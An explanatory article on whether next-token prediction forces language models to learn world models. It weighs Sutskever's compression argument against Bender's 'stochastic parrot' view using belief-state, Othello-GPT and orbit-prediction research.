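# Does next-token prediction require world modeling? Sutskever's argument and the evidence

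## What did Sutskever claim, and what do his critics deny?

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word in a text from the words before it. Researchers disagree about how much a network must learn to do this well. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, argued that a network cannot predict text well unless it represents the people and events that produced the text. The linguist Emily M. Bender and several co-authors hold that such a network only recombines word forms, with no access to what the words are about. They called it a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means random), and the phrase is now used for their whole position.

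### Prediction, surprise and compression

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words, though some experiments use single characters. In next-token prediction, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the network to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the surprisal of that token is −log₂ p bits. Training is meant to lower the loss, which is the average surprisal per token.

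Suppose the next token is one of four names. A model that can't tell which is more likely gives each a probability of 1/4, so its loss is 2 bits. A model that has correctly ruled out two of them gives the right name a probability of 1/2, and its loss is 1 bit. With 90% on the right name, the loss falls to 0.15 bits. But a model that puts 90% on a wrong name and splits the rest evenly gives the right name only 1/30, and its loss is 4.9 bits. The loss therefore favors a model that is exactly as confident as the evidence justifies.

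The same numbers measure compression. If sender and receiver both run the model, the sender needs to transmit only what the model failed to predict, and standard coding methods can encode each token in very close to its surprise in bits. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on Amazon product reviews and reached 1.12 bits per byte. Plain text uses 8 bits per byte, so their network could compress the reviews to about a seventh of their size, not counting the size of the network itself.

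### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever built on that equivalence. On 15 March 2023, the day after GPT-4's release, he talked in public with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA. According to Thompson's edited transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he granted that a network trained to predict the next word seems to learn only statistical correlations, but said that to compress them really well it has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text". He called the text "a projection of the world", a world of people with hopes, motives and situations. The better the network predicts, he argued, the finer the resolution at which it recovers that world. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) runs two of his sentences together, so that the representation itself seems to be the projection. The transcript's version, in which the text is the projection, matters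 for the argument because a projection loses information and the network has only the text to work from.

He met the obvious objection in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month. Of course prediction is statistics, he said, "but what is statistics?" The regularities in text have causes. People produce them, and people have thoughts, feelings and habits of doing things. To predict the next token well is therefore to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". (He went on to infer that a model could extrapolate to a person abler than anyone in its data.)

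Sutskever argued that training lowers a network's loss, and that a lower loss means better compression. The regularities in text have causes, he reasoned, and a network that represents those causes can compress text further than one that stores the regularities one by one. He concluded that training will produce networks that represent the causes. Most of this is hard to dispute, but the conclusion infers what the network does from what would help it. Sutskever supported that step with an illustration and one experimental result.

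Sutskever illustrates his argument with a detective novel. On the last page, the detective has gathered everyone and is about to name the culprit, and the next word is the name. Talking to Huang, Sutskever used the example to explain why GPT-4, which predicts more accurately than its predecessor, understands more. He had also used it the previous October, in Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), when the newest model under discussion was GPT-3. There he presented the link between prediction and understanding as intuitive, and said that a very good system might narrow the suspects to two or three.

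A reader who has followed the clues will lose fewer bits on the culprit's name than one who has not. But a reader can also beat chance by knowing that the obvious suspect in a detective novel is seldom guilty. Saving two bits on one word of a 100,000-word novel also lowers the average loss by only 0.00002 bits per word, which is a very weak incentive to learn to identify the culprit. Training will reward a grasp of the plot only if that grasp also improves predictions of many other words, such as those about who lies, who avoids whom, and who turns up late. It probably does, but the name on the last page is not enough to support the argument by itself.

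On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Sutskever called understanding a nebulous concept and pointed out that prediction error is easy to measure. In Stanford eCorner's April 2023 talk *Inside OpenAI*, he described prediction as the way to "operationalize understanding". This makes sense as an engineering policy, but it is less useful in the dispute with his critics. If understanding simply means low prediction error, then a better predictor understands more by definition, which gives doubters no reason to change their minds. His claim about representation is more substantial.

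### The sentiment neuron

The experimental result dates from 2017. Sutskever told Huang that OpenAI believed from the start that very good compression would lead a network to the "hidden secrets" in its data, at a time when few people saw any point in training networks to predict the next token. Radford and colleagues applied the idea to 82 million Amazon reviews. Their network was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer used in current language models. It learned only to predict the next character and received no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

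The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to the network's 4,096 internal units to test whether they encoded a review's sentiment. The classifier used surprisingly few of them, and one unit held nearly all of the signal. A threshold on that unit alone sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

They also intervened on the network's internal activations to see whether its output changed as expected. The network wrote praise ("Best hammock ever!") when the unit was fixed at 1, and complaints, some with kind words mixed in, when it was fixed at −1. So the unit influenced what the network wrote. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), an announcement Sutskever co-wrote, conjectured that the effect was a general property of certain large networks trained to predict the next step of their input, while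 conceding that the underlying phenomena were "more mysterious than clear".

A reviewer's opinion is a real fact about the source of the text. No single character reveals it, but simple methods can detect it from word forms. On the same IMDB reviews, a classifier that used sequences of up to three words and was trained on labelled examples had already reached 91.87%, less than half a point below the sentiment unit. On a larger set of Yelp reviews, a linear classifier over short word sequences did slightly better than the network's full representation, 95.64% against 95.22%. A stochastic parrot could therefore well have a sentiment neuron. Training on prediction alone did produce a compact internal variable that affected the network's output, which surprised the researchers who found it, but detecting a reviewer's opinion is much easier than solving a murder.

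### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020) defend the rival view in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define form as whatever one can observe of language, such as marks, sounds or bytes, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. Training text consists only of form, so they conclude that a system trained on nothing else has no way to learn meaning.

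In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. One day it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. It manages small talk. Then a bear attacks the islander at the other end, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, and it cannot give a useful answer.

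The story's prediction about behaviour has not held up well. Unlike the octopus, which had read only one correspondence, language models have been trained on much of the web, including text about bears and sticks, and current chatbots give serviceable advice on both. The story's point about meaning does not depend on that prediction, because however much the octopus reads, nothing on the cable connects the word "stick" to actual sticks.

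Sutskever told Huang that networks trained only on text know that red is more similar to orange than to blue, because information about the visual world "slowly leaks in through text". He thinks pictures supply the same information faster. Bender and Koller could accept this observation, because it concerns how colours relate to one another. It doesn't establish whether the word "red" refers to anything for a network that has never had a camera.

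The term "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper mainly about the social harms of large language models. It defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities of how they combine and "without any reference to meaning". It argues that readers find the output coherent because people always interpret language by imagining what its author meant. It also cites experiments with BERT, a 2018 Google language model, whose scores on tests of understanding depended on accidental cues in the questions.

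The paper denies that a model's text is backed by any intent to communicate, any "model of the world" or any representation of what the reader is thinking. The reason given is that training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a reasonable ground for denying intent but a weak one for denying a model of the world, since a system could keep track of how things stand without intending to communicate it. The paper therefore has to rely on the argument from form to deny a model of the world.

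Bender still holds this position. The encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) places the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in the same line as ELIZA, a 1966 program that used simple rules to turn users' statements into questions. Bender considers the newer systems more complex but still "only manipulating linguistic form". According to the LessWrong post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2021 paper, takes a narrower view and now says that "AI systems", as opposed to language models, do not count as stochastic parrots.

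A footnote in Bender's article contains the same kind of inference as Sutskever's argument, from doing a language task well to knowing about the world. In its example, the police refuse protesters a permit either "because they feared violence" or because they advocated it. A translator into French has to know who "they" are, since the pronoun for the police is feminine. Bender writes that surface patterns in text can approximate the answer, but that the general case requires understanding the text and having social knowledge about the world. Bender and Sutskever disagree about whether the models do the task well in the general case or have only a good approximation to it.

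### Three claims

People in this debate conflate three claims about a model and the hidden state of its source. This state is the unseen condition of whatever produces the tokens, such as a reviewer's opinion or a novelist's plan for who committed a fictional crime.

| Claim | Sutskever | Bender and co-authors | Could an experiment settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence: the model's predictions vary with the hidden state of the source | Asserts it, more strongly for better predictors | Can grant it wherever word patterns carry the information; expect failures elsewhere | Yes, by testing outputs on cases where surface cues mislead |
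| Encoding: the model's internals represent that state | Asserts it | Deny it | Yes, for a particular state in a particular model |
| Understanding: the model grasps meaning or intends to communicate | Asserts understanding, as measured by prediction; does not argue for intent | Deny both | Only after the sides agree on what the words mean |

Even if the correct next token depends on some underlying state, a network that predicts it need not encode that state, because a long enough list of memorised cases would also give the right outputs. Finding the state inside a network also doesn't prove that the network uses it, so the 2017 researchers were right to set the sentiment unit's value as well as read it.

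The *Stochastic Parrots* paper argues that steering a model towards a style or topic is not communicative intent. It suggests that one way to tell them apart is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. That is a question about law and social practice, and no measurement of a network's activations could answer it. Sutskever's claim is about representation, so it could be entirely correct without answering that question.

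### What counts as a world model

Encoding is the claim that researchers can test, and they usually call such an encoding a "world model". A network has a world model if it contains an internal representation from which an observer can recover the source's hidden state, and if it uses that representation to make predictions.

A formal version comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. Let w be a state of the world, α the process that turns it into input data, and f₁ the part of the network that turns the data into internal activations. The activations contain a world model if there are two simple functions, g and φ, such that

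g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

Here φ is a simplified description of the world, and g computes that description from the activations. Researchers call a fitted g a probe. For the sentiment neuron, w includes the reviewer and the reviewer's mood, α is the writing and collecting of the review, φ is the label a human reader would give the review, and g picks out one unit. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately.

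The function g must be simple because a complicated one might work out the sentiment itself from a copy of the text held in the activations, and its success would then be little evidence about the network. Li and colleagues add that a world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can read the same description straight from the input. Whether the sentiment neuron meets this condition depends on which functions count as simple. If a simple function can only pick out one coordinate, the network learned something, because no single character of a review reveals its sentiment. But weighted counts of short word sequences can recover most of the information directly from the text, so the case for learning is weaker if they count as simple too.

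Other researchers define a world model differently. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, a world model usually has to capture the effects of actions as well as the present state, so that the program can plan. Some cognitive scientists require a probabilistic model of causes. Li and colleagues' standard is easier to meet in that it requires only the present state, but it is stricter than judging by behaviour, because they do not accept perfect accuracy as proof. They point out that a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to credit such a program with a model of the game.

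## Must a perfect predictor represent what produced the text?

Detective novels are a poor test of Sutskever's argument because nobody can calculate how well an ideal reader would predict one. Researchers can do this calculation exactly for small artificial sources of text, using computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of work on the limits of predicting chaotic systems. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used the theory to work out what a network should contain if it predicts such a source perfectly. They quote Sutskever's remark about understanding the reality behind a token and call this type of intuition "natural, but not formal".

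### Belief states

The sources in these experiments are hidden Markov models. Such a source has a list of hidden states. At each step it emits a token and either moves to another state or stays where it is, with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows those probabilities but sees only the tokens usually can't be sure which state the source is in. The most the observer can have is a probability for each state, and this set of probabilities is the belief state. When token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state j:

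b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) · T⁽ˣ⁾(i, j) / P(x).

Here b(i) is the old probability of state i, and T⁽ˣ⁾(i, j) is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. P(x) is the probability the observer had assigned to x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The Zero-One-Random source emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each step in this cycle. An observer who joins at an unknown point assigns each state a probability of 1/3, so the probability that the next token is 0 is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2.

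If the first token is a 0, either the fixed 0 was due (probability 1/3) and a 1 is due next, or a random bit was due and came up 0 (probability 1/6) and the fixed 0 is due next. Dividing each probability by 1/2, the total probability of seeing a 0, gives 2/3 and 1/3. If the second token is a 1, only the first possibility remains, so the observer knows that a random bit is due next. After "10", the same steps give equal probabilities that the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 is due next.

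| Tokens seen | Belief: 0 due | Belief: 1 due | Belief: random bit due | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In every row, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the belief states differ, and so do the probabilities of later tokens. An observer who remembered only the next-token probabilities would treat "01" and "10" alike. If a 1 comes next, the token after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and equally likely to be 0 or 1 in the second. The two cases are equally common, so this observer's best forecast is a 75% chance of 0, and the average loss on that token is about 0.3 bits higher than necessary.

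The source uses three states to produce its text, but an observer needs seven belief states to predict it, because the observer also has to represent its uncertainty about which state the source is in.

Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* (2001) groups two pasts together exactly when they give the same probabilities to every possible future. It proves in general that no other grouping predicts better, and that no simpler grouping predicts as well. According to *What Is a Macrostate?*, every grouping that predicts optimally is a subdivision of this one. A perfect predictor that carries forward only its internal state must therefore distinguish any two pasts that give different probabilities to possible futures. Sutskever's argument is a theorem to that extent, but the theorem doesn't specify how a predictor stores these distinctions.

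### Reading belief states from a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. The source stays in the same state 90% of the time, and each state emits its own favoured token 77% of the time, so an observer never becomes certain of the state. Plotted in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state, the observer's possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The training data consist only of strings of As, Bs and Cs, so it is a demanding prediction that this fractal will appear inside the network.

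At each token position, a transformer's layers read from and add to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. The researchers fitted a linear probe to predict the belief states from the 64 numbers at the end of that stream, and the probe's output reproduced the fractal. Since a probe that uses many numbers can find patterns that aren't there, they also ran controls. The fractal still appeared in the other 80% of the inputs when they fitted the probe on only 20%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, leaving the fractal intact, the probe placed every point in the middle of the triangle.

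Mess3 has a weakness as a test, because a linear function can recover its belief states from its next-token probabilities, which any good predictor has to compute. The Random-Random-XOR source avoids this. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The researchers measured the distances between the network's activations for each pair of belief states. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in these measurements (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-token probabilities explained only 31% (R² = 0.31).

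So the network kept distinctions that made no difference to the next token, as the theory predicts. But the probe found them only when it read all the layers together, and no single layer held the whole pattern.

Belief updating is sequential, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows how a one-layer transformer handles this on Mess3. Its attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier tokens, in effect starts from the source's long-run average and adds a separate correction for each token, giving distant tokens less weight. This is an approximation, because the right correction for one token depends on the others. The rest of the layer then reshapes the result into something close to the ideal belief state.

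The 2024 study did not intervene on the belief states, so it could not show that the network used them. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did so in six ordinary open language models. The researchers prompted the models with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov sources. They had designed 30 of these themselves, so the models had to infer the source from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers overwrote activations to encode a different belief state, the models' predictions moved to what that state implied. Writing in an unrelated belief state did not produce those predictions.

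The R² values make these results look more decisive than they are. The researchers chose sources that the models could predict well. Even on these, the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, was typically only as accurate as a predictor that uses the last three to five letters. The interventions could also have worked through the next-token probabilities alone, because a belief state determines those probabilities.

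A full belief state can also be very large. Five independent processes with three states each have 243 joint states, so a belief state over all the combinations takes 242 numbers, and a realistic situation would take vastly more. But because the processes are independent, two numbers for each are enough, or ten in all. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five such processes whose outputs they had merged into single tokens, with nothing to mark the parts. The activations came to occupy about ten dimensions.

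Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended this to sources that react to each other, which is somewhat closer to Sutskever's picture of people in a situation. Their probes read a separate belief about each of two interacting agents, with R² values of at least 0.992. Swapping in a different belief about one agent closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the ideal new one, although the swap did not work well for some processes. The experiment shows that a transformer can track two parties separately, but because the agents are simple automata, it provides little evidence about motives.

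The evidence for natural text is more limited. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies 13 candidate belief structures in Google's Gemma-2-9B but calls them preliminary, because a group of features can have the right shape without helping to predict anything.

### Facts that never reach the text

Infinitely many hidden Markov models produce exactly the same text, so a network trained only on that text cannot identify which one produced it. If a novelist decides that the butler was born in Leeds, but no sentence anywhere depends on that fact, a perfect predictor does not need to represent it.

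*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) gives the exact condition for a network's internal vector to be sufficient for predicting a single token: the correct next-token probabilities must be a function of that vector. If the vector loses a distinction that those probabilities depend on, the loss must rise, whatever the rest of the network computes, but losing any other distinction does not raise the loss on that token. For example, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello could keep only the information about the board needed to predict legal moves.

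A network may represent a source differently from how the source's designer would describe it. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) describes networks that encoded some sources in far fewer dimensions than the usual list of hidden states would need. These encodings had the mathematical form of quantum states, although neither the networks nor the sources involved quantum physics. A researcher who probed only for the designer's hidden states could misjudge what such a network had learned.

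This concedes something to Bender and Koller, since a predictor trained on text needs to represent the world only as far as the world affects text. I don't think it concedes much, though, because people write about the same events from many angles, and most facts that anyone cares about affect the wording somewhere.

### Rereading instead of remembering

Shalizi and Crutchfield's result constrains a predictor that can use only its internal state. A transformer can also look back at the earlier tokens in its context. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of the difference. A source emits ACA or BCB with equal probability. The second letter is always C, so the network can produce the same final vector after A as after B. That vector is not a belief state, because it doesn't determine the last letter. The network still predicts perfectly, with a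 loss of one bit on the first letter and none on the others, because when it reaches C, it can look back at the first letter.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, conclude that next-token training puts no pressure on a transformer to compress the past into a compact state at every position. They add a second training goal, which is that a small auxiliary model can predict the transformer's next internal vector from its current vector and the next token. They prove that a transformer that meets both goals perfectly has a belief state at every position, and in their tests the extra goal improved planning and reasoning.

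Hu and colleagues' example shows that perfect prediction doesn't guarantee a compact summary in one place. The information may still be in the network, which can use the earlier tokens and its earlier layers. For example, the Random-Random-XOR transformer encoded its belief states across several layers.

What a network represents depends on its architecture as well as its loss. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) covers networks trained on the steps of simulated walkers that wander over a grid but must reach a fixed endpoint in a set number of steps. Predicting the next step requires less information than the walker's position and the time together provide, but transformers still represented both in a form that a linear probe could read. Recurrent networks, which have no direct access to earlier steps and must carry forward any information they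 need, predicted just as well but did not represent position as a separate stage.

Perfect next-token prediction also does not guarantee that a network could simulate its source internally. Hong constructs a perfect predictor with an internal component that does not affect its output. If the network runs forward on its own internal vectors without reading new tokens, the squared error in that component grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the token loss does not reflect this error.

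### How hard training presses

These theorems concern perfect predictors, and no real language model is one. Whether training gives a model a particular insight depends partly on how much the insight reduces the loss. Working out the culprit in a detective novel reduces it very little. If there are eight equally likely suspects, knowing which name to predict reduces the total loss by 3 bits, or 0.00003 bits per token over 100,000 tokens. If the same novel has 5,000 commas, predicting each one 0.001 bits better reduces the total by 5 bits.

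A defender of Sutskever can reply that such insights recur across many texts. The average saving would still be 0.00003 bits per token across a million such novels, but memorising names would be useless because each book has a different culprit. If keeping track of what people know and want also saved a tenth of a bit on one token in a hundred, that would average 0.001 bits per token, over thirty times the saving from predicting the culprit's name. I find the reply convincing for skills that help predict many kinds of text, and much less so for anything that matters only in one rare kind of passage.

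Training can also miss an insight that would clearly lower the loss. Hu and colleagues tested transformers on a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a centre and the network must write out the path to a named goal. After the first step, the network can copy each next step from a list of connections, so only the first requires looking ahead. With standard next-token training, the networks quickly learned to copy the later steps but only guessed the first, so with five paths they succeeded at most one time in five. Hu and colleagues also prove that once the copying is perfect, learning the first step is at least as hard as learning to tell whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of ones, a task known to be very hard for this kind of training.

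*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) measures how far a small model falls short when the text gives only weak evidence about what produced it. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while its activations were pushed in one of eight directions. The direction lasted about 20 tokens on average before changing to a neighbouring one on a ring, and each token carried only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about it. A transformer trained from scratch on 102 million tokens of this text learned to track the direction. A probe identified it correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with access to the writing model's exact probabilities. The best R² for the belief state was 0.49, far below the values for toy sources. Another transformer, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random, reached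 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the 0.49 comes from recognizing each direction's effect on the text and only a little from learning the ring structure.

An imperfect model may also represent its source in a simplified way. When Shai and colleagues made their five processes slightly dependent on one another in the 2026 experiments, the transformers first learned to treat them as independent, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate. They added dimensions to represent the dependence only later in training.

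## What have researchers found inside models trained only to predict?

A board game has far more possible states than a toy source such as Mess3, but anyone who knows the rules can work out the exact position from the moves. Researchers can therefore check whether a network trained only on lists of moves represents the board. They have studied Othello the most.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on which player holds each square, and a list of moves does not show this directly.

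*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each token was the name of a square, and the network received no rules and no picture of the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any of the games that began with it. On those games, the copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

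They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, hardly better than they did on an untrained network. A probe that was a small neural network got 1.7% wrong on the trained network, compared with about 26% on the untrained one.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a probe this complex might have computed the board itself. To check that the network used the board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce (0.06 errors compared with 2.59), where remembered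 positions could not have helped. The adjustments would not have produced the right new moves if the network had ignored the information the probe was reading.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network linearly encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view, rather than by colour. A linear probe for this encoding was 99.6% accurate, while one for black, white and empty reached only 75%. A linear function can't convert "mine" to "black" because the correspondence reverses after every move. Using the player-relative encoding also made intervention much simpler. Adding one vector to the activations at each layer flipped a disc, with 0.10 errors per position, and adding a different vector erased a disc, with 0.02 errors per position.

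Under the 2025 definition by Li and colleagues, who owns each disc counts as learned, because it depends on the order of the moves and which discs they flipped. The "empty" part of the code does not count, because a square stops being empty as soon as its name appears in the list of moves.

Other researchers have reproduced the main result. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports linear board codes even in single-layer transformers, and *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes similar interventions on chess models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models of different designs on Othello. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, and their internal features matched closely after a linear mapping. GPT-2, one of the seven, still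 had an error rate of 27% when trained on 20,000 games.

Yuan and Søgaard present their result as a counterexample to Bender and Koller's argument that form alone is not enough to learn meaning. The counterexample is limited because the form in Othello is a sequence of moves that completely determines the board, whereas text about bears and sticks doesn't determine the state of any actual bear.

The network uses more than the board code to choose moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often determines the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Most of the board is full by then and the remaining squares are more likely to be legal, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the board code late in the game still changed the predictions correctly, which suggests that the network uses both methods.

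The network does not follow the rules perfectly either. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability it gives to all illegal moves, instead of checking only its top choice, and found that the total rises to 7.1% by move 58. They also describe earlier work on a version trained on real championship games, which are far fewer and less varied than the random ones. That network could predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board.

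### Conflicting rules in one network

Language models learn from texts that describe many worlds, real and fictional. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) recreated this on a small scale by training transformers on pairs of Othello-like games. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In another, it deletes the trapped discs. The same list of moves can therefore lead to different boards in different games.

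The transformers represented the board in much the same way across games. When Chawla and colleagues used a probe fitted on ordinary Othello to edit a model's representation of the board in a variant, the edits worked nearly as well as those made with the variant's own probe.

They also mixed ordinary Othello with a copy that had the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The network's codes for the two boards were nearly identical except for a rotation. The average similarity between corresponding directions, where 1 means identical, was about 0.03 before rotation and 0.98 after the best possible rotation of one code onto the other. Random codes reach 0.68 after the same procedure, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has a lot of freedom to fit 192 directions. When the researchers fed in an ordinary game and applied one rotation to the full activations at any layer but the last,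 the network predicted the right moves under the scrambled names.

This shows that the board code does not depend on particular tokens. It is weaker evidence against the parrot view than the interventions on the board, because scrambling names leaves the statistics of the games unchanged, so a method that only counted which names occur together might also produce two matching codes.

When a list of moves is legal under two sets of rules, a good predictor has to estimate how likely each game is, just as an ideal observer's belief state gives a probability to each hidden state. In the flipping variant, the researchers could read the probability of each game from the model's middle layers and change it by steering a few components. Without steering, ordinary Othello's moves got 48% of the probability the model gave to moves legal in only one of the games. Steering raised that share to 68% or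 lowered it to 1%.

The deleting variant gave a different result. Of 20 million random games under its rules, only about 19 are legal in ordinary Othello after ten moves. On such games, the probe for the variant's board was about 67% accurate, against 99% for the ordinary board. Because these games are so rare, tracking both boards would have improved the network's predictions almost not at all, and the network largely did not track the variant's board.

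### Orbits without gravity

The strongest evidence against Sutskever's argument comes from simulated planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. On systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r:

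F = G m₁m₂ / r².

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer had gone beyond Kepler's laws and learned Newton's. The probes above read activations, but their "inductive bias probe" tests how the model learns from new data. The researchers fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on small new datasets whose answers depend only on the state in the proposed world model. They then check whether its answers on new inputs also depend only on that state. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should easily learn to predict force, because force is a simple function of masses and positions.

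The transformer's predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. The researchers fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force, then used a search program to find a short formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance. When the predictions came from a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions, the search found Newton's law every time.

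The five formulas are good evidence that the transformer did not have the right law in a form it could readily use. They do not prove that it contained five laws, because a search program that fits formulas to poor predictions may well find a different formula in each sample.

In these simulations a planet is so light compared with its sun that its mass hardly affects its path. A transformer could therefore predict the path perfectly without learning the mass, which might make the test unfair. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data, so that only distance varied within a system. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was again wrong.

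Their Othello results are more mixed. They compared a transformer trained on Othello moves with an untrained copy, after fine-tuning both on the same new tasks.

| Test | Untrained copy | Trained on moves |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer when two games reach the same board (1 is best) | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gives different answers for different boards (1 is best) | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on which colour has more discs | 75% | 96% |
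| Accuracy on whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half | 86% | 97% |

The first two rows come from the inductive bias probe, which used only 100 examples per dataset and assigned answers to boards at random. By that measure, training on moves did not make the transformer more inclined to rely on the board. But the same training helped a lot with natural questions about the board, as the last two rows show.

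Part of the explanation is that the trained networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks of another design, called Mamba, to write out the whole board. Even when a network wrote the wrong board, that board often allowed exactly the right set of moves. The networks had recovered enough of the board to list the legal moves, which is all their training required.

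This is consistent with the results of Nanda and colleagues, whose linear probes needed around 100,000 examples to converge. A network can have an almost complete representation of the board that a well-trained probe can read, and still rely on something coarser when it has to learn a new task from 100 examples.

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the others. The prompt did not mention that these numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law is in countless textbooks, so the models had probably learned it but failed to recognise where it applied. All three date from 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced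 them.

### Kepler's model predicts better

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the orbit transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so at the start of training the network had no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned only a rough map of space, with an R² of 0.86 between the best linear estimate of a coordinate from the network and its true value. Without accurate positions, the network could not accurately compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

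They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates instead. Small errors built up quickly when a network predicted many steps ahead, so the researchers added noise to the positions during training to make the network more robust. With that change, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens.

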